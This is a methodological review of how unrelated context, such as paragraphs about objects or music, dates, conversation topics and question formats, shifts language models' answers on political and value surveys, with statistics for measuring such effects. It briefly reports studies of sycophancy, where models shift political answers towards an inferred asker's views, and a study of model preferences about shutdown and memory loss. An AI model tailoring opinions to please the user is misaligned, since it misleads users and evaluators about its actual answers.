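However, a paragraph may leave a visible trace in an answer without changing the opinion. The blog posts about sinks and about reggae both expressed strong agreement that globalisation should serve humanity rather than corporations. A paragraph could also change an answer without leaving a trace.

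D'Avenia and Basile roughly counted how often the model adopted a role by searching for answers containing "As a ...", leaving out phrases such as "As a neutral assistant". The phrase appeared in about 60% of answers with no paragraph, 54–65% after a paragraph about an object and 73–84% after one about a genre of music. By this count, speaking as the object can't explain much of the shift that the objects caused, but the count is a poor measure of role-playing. It includes stock phrases such as "As a leader", and it was lowest for Trump, at 53%, although his paragraph had the largest effect and the model plainly imitated him.

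### What the experiment can't settle

Each topic had only one text. The 40 questionnaires varied the wording of the question but never the paragraph, so the results cover only one passage about tables, and a different one might have had no effect. Lynch's winter-break experiment had the same weakness.

The overall test of whether the paragraphs affected answers gave extremely small p-values, around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the altered Llama. But that test included the paragraphs about presidents, so it would have been significant even if the paragraphs about objects had made no difference. The evidence on irrelevant text comes from D'Avenia and Basile's tests of single paragraphs, which used a statistical model that accounts for differences between wordings.

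All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the altered ones are not the models people normally use. When the original Llama took a position, the altered version gave exactly the same answer 68% of the time and agreed on the direction 84% of the time, so removing refusals evidently changed some opinions too. The experiment also had no multiple-choice version, so it can't show whether the same paragraphs would affect a forced choice.

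### Values after music, conversation and code

The idea of using Wikipedia paragraphs on music came from *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, by Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023). They did use multiple choice, giving an early version of GPT-3.5 two questionnaires designed for people. One measures ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power, and the other measures six cultural values, such as individualism.

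In one experiment, the researchers put a paragraph about one of six music genres before each question. In another, they put a short conversation there about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke. In the third, they rewrote the question itself in another format, such as Python code, C++ code or a configuration file, without adding unrelated text. They asked each question separately and repeated every questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options.

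The conversations and the formats significantly changed all 16 values. For instance, the model valued indulgence more after a conversation about a joke than after one about grammar. The music paragraphs significantly changed every value except power, power distance and masculinity. Kovač and colleagues compared the contexts with one another, whereas D'Avenia and Basile compared answers with and without each paragraph.

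### Three kinds of stability

Psychologists have several ways to measure whether people's values stay the same, and Kovač and colleagues applied three of them to the model:

- The change in average level compares a value's mean score in two contexts. Cohen's d expresses it as the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
- Ipsative stability concerns the order of values within one respondent. It is the correlation between a respondent's value scores in the two contexts, and is high if someone who puts benevolence above power in one context also does so in the other.
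- Rank-order stability concerns the order of respondents on one value. It is high if the people who care most about tradition in one context also care most about it in the other.

These measures can give different results. If three respondents score 5, 4 and 3 on benevolence in one context and 3, 4 and 5 in another, the average stays the same but the order of respondents reverses. If a respondent's scores on all ten values drop by one point, the averages change but the order of values doesn't.

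The table shows the most extreme result for GPT-3.5 on the first two measures, and the average across the ten personal values on the third. The last row shows the least stable result among the studies of people that Kovač and colleagues used for comparison. Some of those studies followed children for two years, young adults for eight years, or soldiers through six months in Afghanistan. Others tried to influence people's values.

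| What changed | Largest change in average (d) | Lowest ipsative correlation | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music paragraph | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Conversation topic | 4.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Format of the question | 5.86 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| People | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Comparing the model's figures for average level with people's is misleading, because Cohen's d divides a change in score by the variation among respondents. Kovač and colleagues treated the 50 orders of the answer options as 50 respondents, an analogy they call imperfect but sound. But one model's answers usually vary much less across shuffled options than answers vary across different people, so the same change produces a larger d and makes the model look far less stable. If a score drops by half a point, d is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 1, as it might be among people, and 5 when it is 0.1, as it might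 be among shuffled questionnaires.

The rank-order figures have a similar problem. They measure whether the shuffled questionnaires that scored highest for tradition after a jazz paragraph also scored highest after a gospel paragraph. There is little reason to expect that, because the differences between the questionnaires come from arbitrary ordering, not from lasting differences between people.

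Ipsative stability is the fairest of the three comparisons, since it concerns the order of values within a single questionnaire. The music paragraphs had only a modest effect on this order, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92. A finding that the model puts benevolence above power would probably still hold after a paragraph about jazz, even though the scores themselves would change. But when the researchers moved the questions from a chat into C++ code, the original order was almost entirely lost.

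Kovač and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a model as an individual with values of its own. In their view, a model has learned from texts by many writers and can answer from many perspectives, and the context determines which one it uses. The metalhead on the podcast fits this account. It is harder to say which perspective a paragraph about tables would bring out, or why that perspective would favour free markets in one model but not in another. Researchers can attribute almost any shift to a hidden perspective after the fact, so correctly predicting the direction of a shift before the test would be better evidence.

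### Simulated people drift together

A later study, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), tested 21 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, all now old. Each model first had a short conversation on one of the same five topics with a second copy of itself that played a human user. The first copy then answered a question from the personal values questionnaire.

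Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model without a persona, with an ipsative correlation of 0.84 between topics. Qwen (72B) reached 0.73 and the largest Llama 2 chat model only 0.47. The two human studies used for comparison found correlations of 0.66 over two years of childhood and 0.59 over eight years of early adulthood. A few messages about chess should change a respondent's answers much less than years of growing up, so a score above 0.66 doesn't show that a model is as stable as a person, while a score below 0.59 is a clearer sign of instability.

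The researchers also told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. These were distinct respondents, so rank-order stability had its ordinary meaning. The best model reached 0.43 with the fictional characters and 0.50 with the real people, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 in the human studies. Some of the instability may come from the random order of the answer options rather than from the conversation.

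Longer conversations made the order of the characters even less stable. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the rank-order correlation dropped from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43. Yet each character's own order of values stayed as stable as before. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters were drifting towards a similar set of values. A researcher who simulates a public and checks each respondent for consistency could miss this, because each would stay consistent while the differences between them disappeared.

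Choices outside the questionnaire were also unstable. The highest rank-order correlation between conversation topics was 0.31 when the characters decided how many coins to give a beggar, and 0.16 when they decided what to do with a lost bag. But it was 0.68 when the simulated real people decided how much time to devote to religious practice.

### Long reading and debate

Newer models also change their answers after long texts, but the best evidence comes from texts related to the questions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 questions, in which they had to support or oppose proposals on political issues such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, and answered again.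 In a second condition, the models searched the web and wrote a report on the same subjects.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Research probably had less effect because the models collected only short excerpts and summaries, not whole books. GPT-5's low figure after research also suggests that its answers don't change just because a conversation continues. However, the models never read a long text on an unrelated subject, such as a chemistry textbook, so the study can't show how many of the changes came from the texts' political content and how many from their length.

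Geng and colleagues report that models' answers generally moved towards the politics of a text they had read, and moved further after conservative texts than after progressive ones. They attribute the difference to the models' initial answers, only 18% to 41% of which were conservative, so a conservative text had more answers to change.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the changes came from passages about the issue in question. Using three texts from each side and ten issues, they hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each issue. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and it still changed 90% with 200 sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than its specific information about an issue.

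Their other results make this less certain. Given only the ten most closely related sentences from the conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 77% of its answers. Those few sentences alone had nearly the full effect, as did the rest of the book without them. Even with the sentences hidden, the model was reading a political book whose general outlook could suggest an answer on almost any issue. Each percentage also covers only about 30 cases, from three texts and ten issues.

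Arguments aimed at the model had a much larger effect. GPT-5 changed 73% of its answers after another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it, and 55% after a debate. These percentages aren't comparable with those for reading, because the questions concerned moral dilemmas and the safety of users' requests. The researchers also paired models from different families, which often disagreed on such questions.

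### Where irrelevant text ends

A person who changes their mind about gun control after reading a book on the subject may have learned something, so we call that persuasion. If a paragraph about a sink changes their answer, the influence is incidental, because the paragraph gives them no reason to change it. Some text falls between these cases because it contains no argument about the issue but reveals who is asking or what kind of answer they would like.

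*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses this kind of text, putting a single sentence before items from the Political Compass Test and Pew surveys. The sentence identifies the asker as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, or a researcher from a think tank or university. It contains no information about the issue, so it gives no reason to change a view on it. But it may lead to sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The sentence is therefore incidental for an auditor who wants a model's usual answers, but not for one testing for sycophancy.

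A user's earlier conversations can reveal the same information without stating it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants compared models' answers on political topics, written with and without access to the participants' own chat history. They also judged how well the models could infer their political views from that history. A model may be able to guess something about a user even from coding questions and holiday plans that look unrelated to politics.

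Even a political book can be incidental context if the user doesn't offer it as an argument. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a conservative policy book, then asks for the model's own view on banning single-use plastics. If the summary changes the model's answer, the user gets a different opinion without having asked for one, and may not know that the book was the cause.

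## Measuring the effect of context

Before attributing a change in a model's answers to the context, an evaluator has to know how much the answers vary when the context stays the same. An answer that changes when the date or a paragraph in the prompt changes might have changed anyway, because of random sampling or because the provider updated the model.

### The basic comparison

The evaluator gives the same model the same items in two or more contexts and keeps everything else fixed, including the order of the answer options and the batch size. If a company hosts the model, the evaluator should also alternate between the contexts. Otherwise, an update halfway through the experiment would affect some contexts and not others.

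An evaluator can measure the noise baseline by running the same context more than once. Suppose 8% of a model's answers change when the evaluator adds a paragraph about jazz. If 7% also change between two runs without the paragraph, nearly all of the 8% is noise. The date experiments by Zahran and colleagues used questions with right answers. Reruns with the same date gave identical text, so the baseline was zero and the date caused every difference they measured between two dates.

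A fixed random seed can make the baseline misleadingly low. For tests that needed long answers, such as mathematics, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sampled tokens at random but used the same seed each time, so reruns with the same date were identical. The change of date must therefore have triggered the differences between dates, but changing the seed might have caused differences just as large. Once a new date changes one early word, the remaining random draws apply to a different text, much as they would in a fresh sample. Repeating one date with several seeds would have shown how much of the variation came from ordinary sampling.

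The design also needs a control, because almost any edit to a prompt can reverse an answer when the model is nearly split between options. A good control is an arbitrary change with the same number of tokens. To test a paragraph about gospel music, for example, an evaluator could compare it with equally long paragraphs about bottles or drainpipes. If the gospel paragraph changes 8% of the answers and the controls change as many, in the same directions, the subject of gospel music has no additional effect. With ten such controls, the evaluator can see whether the gospel paragraph's effect falls outside their usual range.

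### How far the answers moved

Consider an item with four ordered options, scored from 1 to 4. The table shows a model's response distribution in two contexts, as percentages.

| Option | Context A | Context B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | +5 |

The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs:

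TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)| = ½ (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.15

The mean shift takes the order of the options into account. The average answer is 2.40 in context A and 2.65 in context B, a shift of 0.25 points. Here the 1-Wasserstein distance is also 0.25, because probability moves only up the scale.

Context can change the distribution of answers without changing the mean. If the distribution in context B were 20, 40, 20 and 20%, the mean would still be 2.40, but the total variation distance would be 0.20. The model's answers would have become more polarised, but an evaluator who reported only the mean would find no context effect.

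Churn is the share of items whose chosen answer changes, so it counts each item as either changed or unchanged. In context A, greedy decoding picks option 2, which leads option 3 by 0.51 logits. In context B the two options tie, so an evaluator might record a change or no change depending on how the tie is broken.

Estimating the distribution from repeated runs introduces sampling error. With 100 runs, the standard error of a share near 50% is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The 10-point drop for option 2 is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 16% of the time. The evaluator would need about 390 runs in each context to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop.

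Random differences between samples also inflate total variation distance, because it can't be negative. Two sets of 100 answers, both from context A, would have an average distance of about 0.09. A measured distance of 0.15 between two contexts is therefore weaker evidence of an effect than it would be if chance alone produced a distance of zero.

The choice of measure can decide whether a result is statistically significant. With 100 runs in each context, a test of whether the two distributions in the table differ in any way gives a p-value of 0.16. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the context has no effect. A test of the mean shift gives 0.03, because it is more sensitive when all the changes are in the same direction, as they are here. Evaluators should choose the measure before they see the results, or they may pick whichever one gives a significant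 result. Those who can read the option probabilities directly avoid the sampling error that comes from estimating them with a limited number of runs.

### The parts of a score

When several models answer under several contexts, an evaluator can split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + context effect + model-by-context interaction + noise

The table gives an invented example, the percentage of left-leaning answers from two models with and without a date in the prompt.

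| | No date | 25 December | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 57 | 58.5 |
| Model B | 54 | 59 | 56.5 |
| Average | 57 | 58 | 57.5 |

The model effect is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the date's context effect is +0.5. If these were the only effects, Model A would score 59 with the date. It scores 57, so the interaction is −2. For Model B, the interaction is +2.

A context effect moves every model's level by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. It matters when an evaluator compares models with a fixed standard, such as the average human respondent. The interaction can reverse a ranking, as it does here because it is larger than the model effect. Noise can also change both levels and rankings, but it shrinks as the evaluator adds runs. The interaction averages out only over more dates, not over more runs with the same date. With one noisy run of each combination, the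 evaluator can't tell interaction from noise.

On questions with correct answers, dates seem to affect accuracy mainly through their interaction with the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues correlated the accuracies of every pair of models across the year, and the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.25, centred on zero. A strong shared effect of the date would have made them clearly positive. On opinion items, however, the Wikipedia paragraph about Donald Trump had a context effect, moving the economic scores of both the Llama and the Mistral models to the right.

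Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this kind of breakdown to a larger experiment on questions without right answers, varying the question format rather than incidental context. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as being shut down or losing its memory between conversations. Each question came in five formats, with five repeats. In some formats the model chose between two outcomes, and in others Hung measured how many points it would give up to avoid one.

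The analysis covered five of the models, because the other three gave too many unusable answers. Differences between models that persisted across formats made up 2.7% of the total variance, while differences that changed with the format made up 18.6%. So about 88% of the difference between models' preferences depended on the format. To find out how high this figure could be by chance, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. The figure still averaged 28% in those studies, but never exceeded 44%.

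Some of the disagreement may not be error, since choosing between two outcomes and giving up points to avoid one could measure different things. Hung's projections are still useful for planning. They use a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in a model's measured preferences that a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(format)/f + V(noise)/(f × r)]

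V(model) is the variance between models that persists across formats, V(format) is the variance between models that changes with the format, f is the number of formats and r is the number of repeats. With five formats and five repeats, reliability was 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, whereas doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52, because f divides both unwanted terms and r divides only one. For the same reason, five runs on each of ten dates should give a more reliable measurement than fifty runs on one date.

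### Mixed models and multiple tests

Answers from one experiment are rarely independent of each other. In the political experiment by D'Avenia and Basile, the 40 questionnaires for each paragraph came from only ten wordings and four instructions to take a clear position. A linear mixed model takes this into account:

score = baseline + paragraph + wording + instruction + noise

The researchers treated the paragraphs as fixed effects, estimating a separate shift in scores for each one. They treated the wordings and instructions as random effects, meaning samples from many possible ones, and estimated how much scores vary between them. Each wording has its own starting score, so the model compares questionnaires with and without a paragraph under the same wording. Scores varied more between wordings than between instructions on the economic axis, but the reverse was true on the social axis.

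D'Avenia and Basile's statistical model assumes that a paragraph shifts the answers by the same amount under every wording, apart from independent noise. But a paragraph about tables might shift a language model's answers much more under the podcast wording than under the blog-post wording. Answers to the four questionnaires with the podcast wording would then tend to shift together, and the p-values would be too small. Adding random slopes, which let the paragraph's effect vary by wording, would correct for this.

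Testing many contexts also raises the chance of a false positive. D'Avenia and Basile tested 18 paragraphs on each axis. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 60%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Zahran and colleagues used it in their search for harmful dates, which covered 24 combinations of model and benchmark. In one combination, they found a date that lowered the score of gpt-oss (20B) on IFEval by 15.6 points. Of the 96 answers, 23 went from right to wrong, which implies that 8 went from wrong to right. They used an exact McNemar test, which ignores answers that didn't switch and treats each switch as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would occur by chance 1.1% of the time. This would be significant in a single test, but not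 at the corrected threshold of 0.05/24, or 0.2%. The same test works for opinion items if the evaluator counts switches to the left and to the right.

A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It finds the highest-ranked p-value at or below its threshold and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. D'Avenia and Basile used the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is valid however the tests depend on one another. Their 18 tests are dependent because they all share the same baseline, the questionnaires without a paragraph.

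The choice of correction determined whether the sink paragraph's effect on the economic score counted as significant. The effect had the 12th smallest p-value, 0.02. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold at that rank would have been 0.033, and the effect would have been significant. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides that threshold by about 3.5, which gives 0.0095, so the effect was not significant.

The correction also depends on which tests an evaluator includes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. This works if the researchers choose the main tests before seeing the results. Otherwise they could move tests with disappointing results to the exploratory group, making the correction easier for the remaining tests to pass.

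### When a wording shifts every simulated person

Simulated surveys are especially prone to false positives, because hundreds of respondents can all come from one model. In May 2026, Helm and Priebe proposed a test for this situation in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. As an example with no right answers, they told ten Mistral and Qwen models to answer as 100 shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each simulated shopper read a customer's request for sneakers or boots and said whether they would also be interested in buying them. They worded the sneaker request in 50 ways and the boot request in 25, and asked each question 20 times.

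To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker wordings into two groups and compared them as if they described different products. They first used a sign test, which counts how many personas said yes more often to one group than to the other. The test should find a difference in 5% of samples by chance. With 50 personas, it found a difference in 31% to 72% of samples for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered yes, so the test could not find a difference.

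The sign test fails because it treats the personas as independent. If one simulated shopper is more interested in "trainers" than in "athletic casual shoes", the others probably are too, since the same model produces all their answers. Fifty personas may therefore provide little more evidence than ten. Adding personas made false positives more frequent because it made differences between wordings appear more statistically significant.

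Helm and Priebe describe the wording effect on the logit scale:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that persona i says yes to wording j, pᵢ is that persona's usual probability, uⱼ is the shift that the wording causes in every persona, and εᵢⱼ is a shift specific to one persona. In the nine models, the shared shift accounted for 9% to 48% of the variance between wordings.

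The published equations add the same uⱼ to both products. If the experiment had matched them, the shared shift would have cancelled out of the comparison and the sign test would have been valid. But the two groups contained different wordings, so nothing cancelled. An evaluator who measures a context effect can cancel any shift that a wording causes in both contexts by using identical item wordings in each.

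Helm and Priebe's own test treats each pair of wordings as one observation. For each pair, it averages the difference between the two products over all personas. Suppose five pairs give differences of 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2 percentage points, with an average of 4. If shoppers had no real preference, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. Of the 2⁵, or 32, combinations, only the original and the one with every sign reversed do, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

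With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so no result can reach the 5% level, however large the difference. With six pairs, the p-value can be as low as 0.031. Yet Helm and Priebe report that with five wordings their test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of samples. Their procedure draws combinations of signs at random instead of listing them all, which is easy with so few wordings. A p-value estimated from random draws can fall below 0.05 when the exact one is 0.0625, which may explain the result.

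The test kept false positives to at most 8% of samples. It detected real differences far more often when more wordings were used. For Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model with 50 personas, it detected a difference in 16% of samples with 5 wordings and 20 repeats, but in 67% with 20 wordings and 5 repeats, although both designs need the same number of answers. With 5 wordings and 5 repeats, increasing the number of personas from 10 to 50 did not change the detection rate.

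The same reasoning applies to unrelated paragraphs, since adding simulated respondents can't make up for having only one paragraph about jazz.

### Why the worst and best dates mislead

Studies often summarise a context effect as the gap between the best and worst scores. On average, this gap grows with the number of contexts, even if all the scores come from the same distribution. The table shows the average gap for independent, normally distributed scores.

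| Number of dates | Average gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 366 | 5.9 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all 366 dates of 2024. With that many dates, chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of about six standard deviations between the best and worst. For Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, the standard deviation was 0.52 points (0.78% of a mean accuracy of about 67%). The gap between its best and worst dates was 2.11 points, or about four standard deviations, which is less than expected from chance.

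The gap is smaller than chance would produce under those assumptions, so it gives no reason to think any date was unusually good or bad for the model. The assumptions evidently don't hold exactly. Dates in the same month share most of their text, which may make their scores similar, and a score can't vary much if only a few answers are close enough to switch. The expected difference between two ordinary dates is about 0.6 points, which is a much better guide than the gap to how much a score might change if an evaluator ran the test on a different day.

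Gaps from different numbers of dates aren't comparable either. On GPQA, the nine open models had an average gap of 3.8 points between their best and worst days over a year, and GPT-5.1's scores varied by up to 4 points in one week. A 4-point gap over seven dates would suggest a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, whereas the open models' average gap over a year would suggest 0.6 to 1 point, depending on whether the gap spans six standard deviations or four, as it did for Llama. GPT-5.1 may therefore have varied more from day to day, although changes on OpenAI's servers could have contributed.

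A small sample gives a poor estimate of a standard deviation, even though the standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared a standard deviation of 0.78% across dates with one of 0.48% across types of graphics processor, but they calculated the second from only three processors. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.25% to 3% for the processor figure and about 0.4% to 1.2% for batch size, which had eight settings. Both intervals include 0.78%, so these data don't establish that the date matters more than the processor or the batch size.

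The number of questions also affects how to read the gap. The paper's appendix lists 14,042 MMLU questions, so each answer would change the score by 0.007 points and the reported gaps could take almost any value. But 16 of the 18 gaps reported for MMLU, with and without solved examples in the prompt, are multiples of 1/285, as they would be if only 285 questions were used. A random figure would match such a multiple only about 3% of the time.

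The researchers therefore probably measured most of the date effects on 285 questions. MMLU's development set has five questions on each of 57 subjects, which makes exactly 285, but the paper doesn't mention using it. The paper's accuracies for prompts without a date mostly don't fit these steps, so those runs may have used a different set.

If there were 285 questions, Llama answered six more correctly with its best date than with its worst, and one standard deviation was about one and a half answers. Two models with similar scores could swap places in the ranking because of one or two answers.

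### The tested items and new items

With greedy decoding and an otherwise fixed setup, the difference between two contexts is exact for the items tested, so it needs no error bar. If a new date switches five of a model's answers on a political questionnaire to the right and two to the left, repeating the comparison will give the same result.

The claim that this date makes the model more right-leaning also covers questions that the evaluator didn't ask, and seven switches are a small sample for judging those. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time, so the result provides almost no evidence about new questions.

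*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for tests with right answers. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the American standards agency that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

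The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. For Llama's 67% on 285 questions, it is 2.8 points, five times the standard deviation across dates. The choice of questions therefore matters much more than the choice of date for a general claim about the model's knowledge. The formula is wrong for comparing two dates on the same questions, because most of the differences between questions cancel out.

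Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which extend the linear mixed model to outcomes such as right or wrong and treat the questions as random effects. In their analysis of 22 models, this gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, average scores were about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-validity task. The models were more consistent on each table-reading question, but their performance varied more from one table-reading question to another. An evaluator who finds variation between questions should add questions, while one who finds inconsistency on the same question should add runs.

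These methods extend a result only to items like those tested. Of the 96 MMLU questions that Zahran and colleagues used, 75 were on anatomy and astronomy, so no statistical model could extend their findings to law or history. Opinion questionnaires have the same limitation. The 62 statements of the Political Compass Test are not a random sample of all possible political questions, and a context that shifts answers to them might have no effect on a questionnaire about local government.

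## Whether context effects undermine evaluations that use survey items

A context effect matters to an evaluator only if it could change the conclusion drawn from the answers. Two concepts from psychological testing, reliability and validity, help to judge this. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it measures what the evaluator claims it measures. The studies below used opinion questions or political judgments without right answers, except for a survey about the 2024 American election, which mostly asked for facts, descriptions and predictions.

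A measurement can be reliable without being valid. If a model answers no to every question, its score will be the same each time, but that score will depend on how many items count a no as left-wing. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of them. Yes was the progressive position on 23 of the referendums and the conservative position on 17, so a model that always voted no would take the conservative side on 23 of those 40 and look slightly conservative.

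Poor reliability also limits validity. If the errors in a measurement are random, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. In Hung's experiment on the preferences of AI models, reliability was 0.35, so the correlation between the preference scores and the models' behaviour elsewhere could be no higher than about 0.59.

How reliable a result looks depends on what changes between repetitions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to vote on bills and court cases and to answer survey questions. When they repeated the same prompts at a temperature of zero (effectively greedy decoding), the median agreement was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling the answer options also changed little, except in the smallest model. But high agreement between identical prompts doesn't show that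 the answers would stay the same if the prompt had a different date or an unrelated paragraph before the question.

### Claims that a model picks an option

The best-known sceptical study, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), reviewed 12 papers that had given models the Political Compass Test. Ten used prompts that pushed the model to choose one of the test's four options, and only three tested robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompt.

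Röttger and colleagues then gave the test to ten models without pressing them to choose an option. The most compliant model chose one for 76% of the 62 statements, and four models never did. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. When the prompt required a choice, GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 still rarely did. A report that GPT-3.5 "agrees" with a statement therefore described how it answered when told to choose.

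Trivial differences in wording also changed the choice. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral (7B) for an opinion in ten nearly identical ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

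When the models answered in free text instead of multiple choice, their majority answer changed on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. All of these changes were from agreement to disagreement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have influenced the answers.

These models are long out of date, and ten wordings give a model many chances to contradict itself. The instability was also concentrated in some of the items. GPT-3.5 never contradicted itself across the ten wordings on 39 statements, and Mistral never did on 48.

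Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that inconsistency was similarly concentrated in certain topics. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases, related questions and translations. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when a model gives the same distribution of answers each time and about 0.46 when it switches completely between two options. Across related questions, Llama 3 (70B) scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Models were generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on the controversial ones that political surveys usually ask about.

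Similar evidence exists for current chatbots. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations in the consumer apps of Anthropic, Google and Mistral to rate 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. He asked them twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. On average, 94% of the ratings were within one point of the action's median. When two configurations rated the same action on the same day, their ratings had opposite signs in only 4.3% of comparisons.

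Yet the chatbots' ratings of some actions differed widely. Ratings of the reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5. An expansion of parole and asylum admissions was rated positively 54% of the time, negatively 29% of the time and zero otherwise. Even when the average rate of disagreement is low, a particular item may be one of the few whose answers vary, so an evaluator who makes a claim about that item has to test it in several contexts.

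### Claims that a model leans one way

An average over many items should be more stable than any single answer. The table shows some of the positions that Röttger and colleagues found on the Political Compass Test. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Model | Wording of the request | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
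| Mistral (7B) | how it "perceives" the statement | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | how it "perceives" the statement | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model moved about three points between these two wordings, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. The researchers selected the largest differences, so two ordinary wordings would usually give closer results. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. The claim that they leaned left on this test therefore holds, but the shifts were too large to support any claim about how far left they leaned.

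A context effect can reverse a lean more easily when the score is close to the centre. In the experiment by D'Avenia and Basile, paragraphs about household objects moved one Llama model's economic score about a point to the right. A shift of that size would move a score of −0.5 across the centre but leave a score of −3 on the left.

A model can also lean consistently one way on one questionnaire and show no lean on another. Two questionnaires meant to measure the same thing should give similar results, a property psychologists call convergent validity. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on this ground, citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. However, it limits its conclusions to positions on the Political Compass Test.

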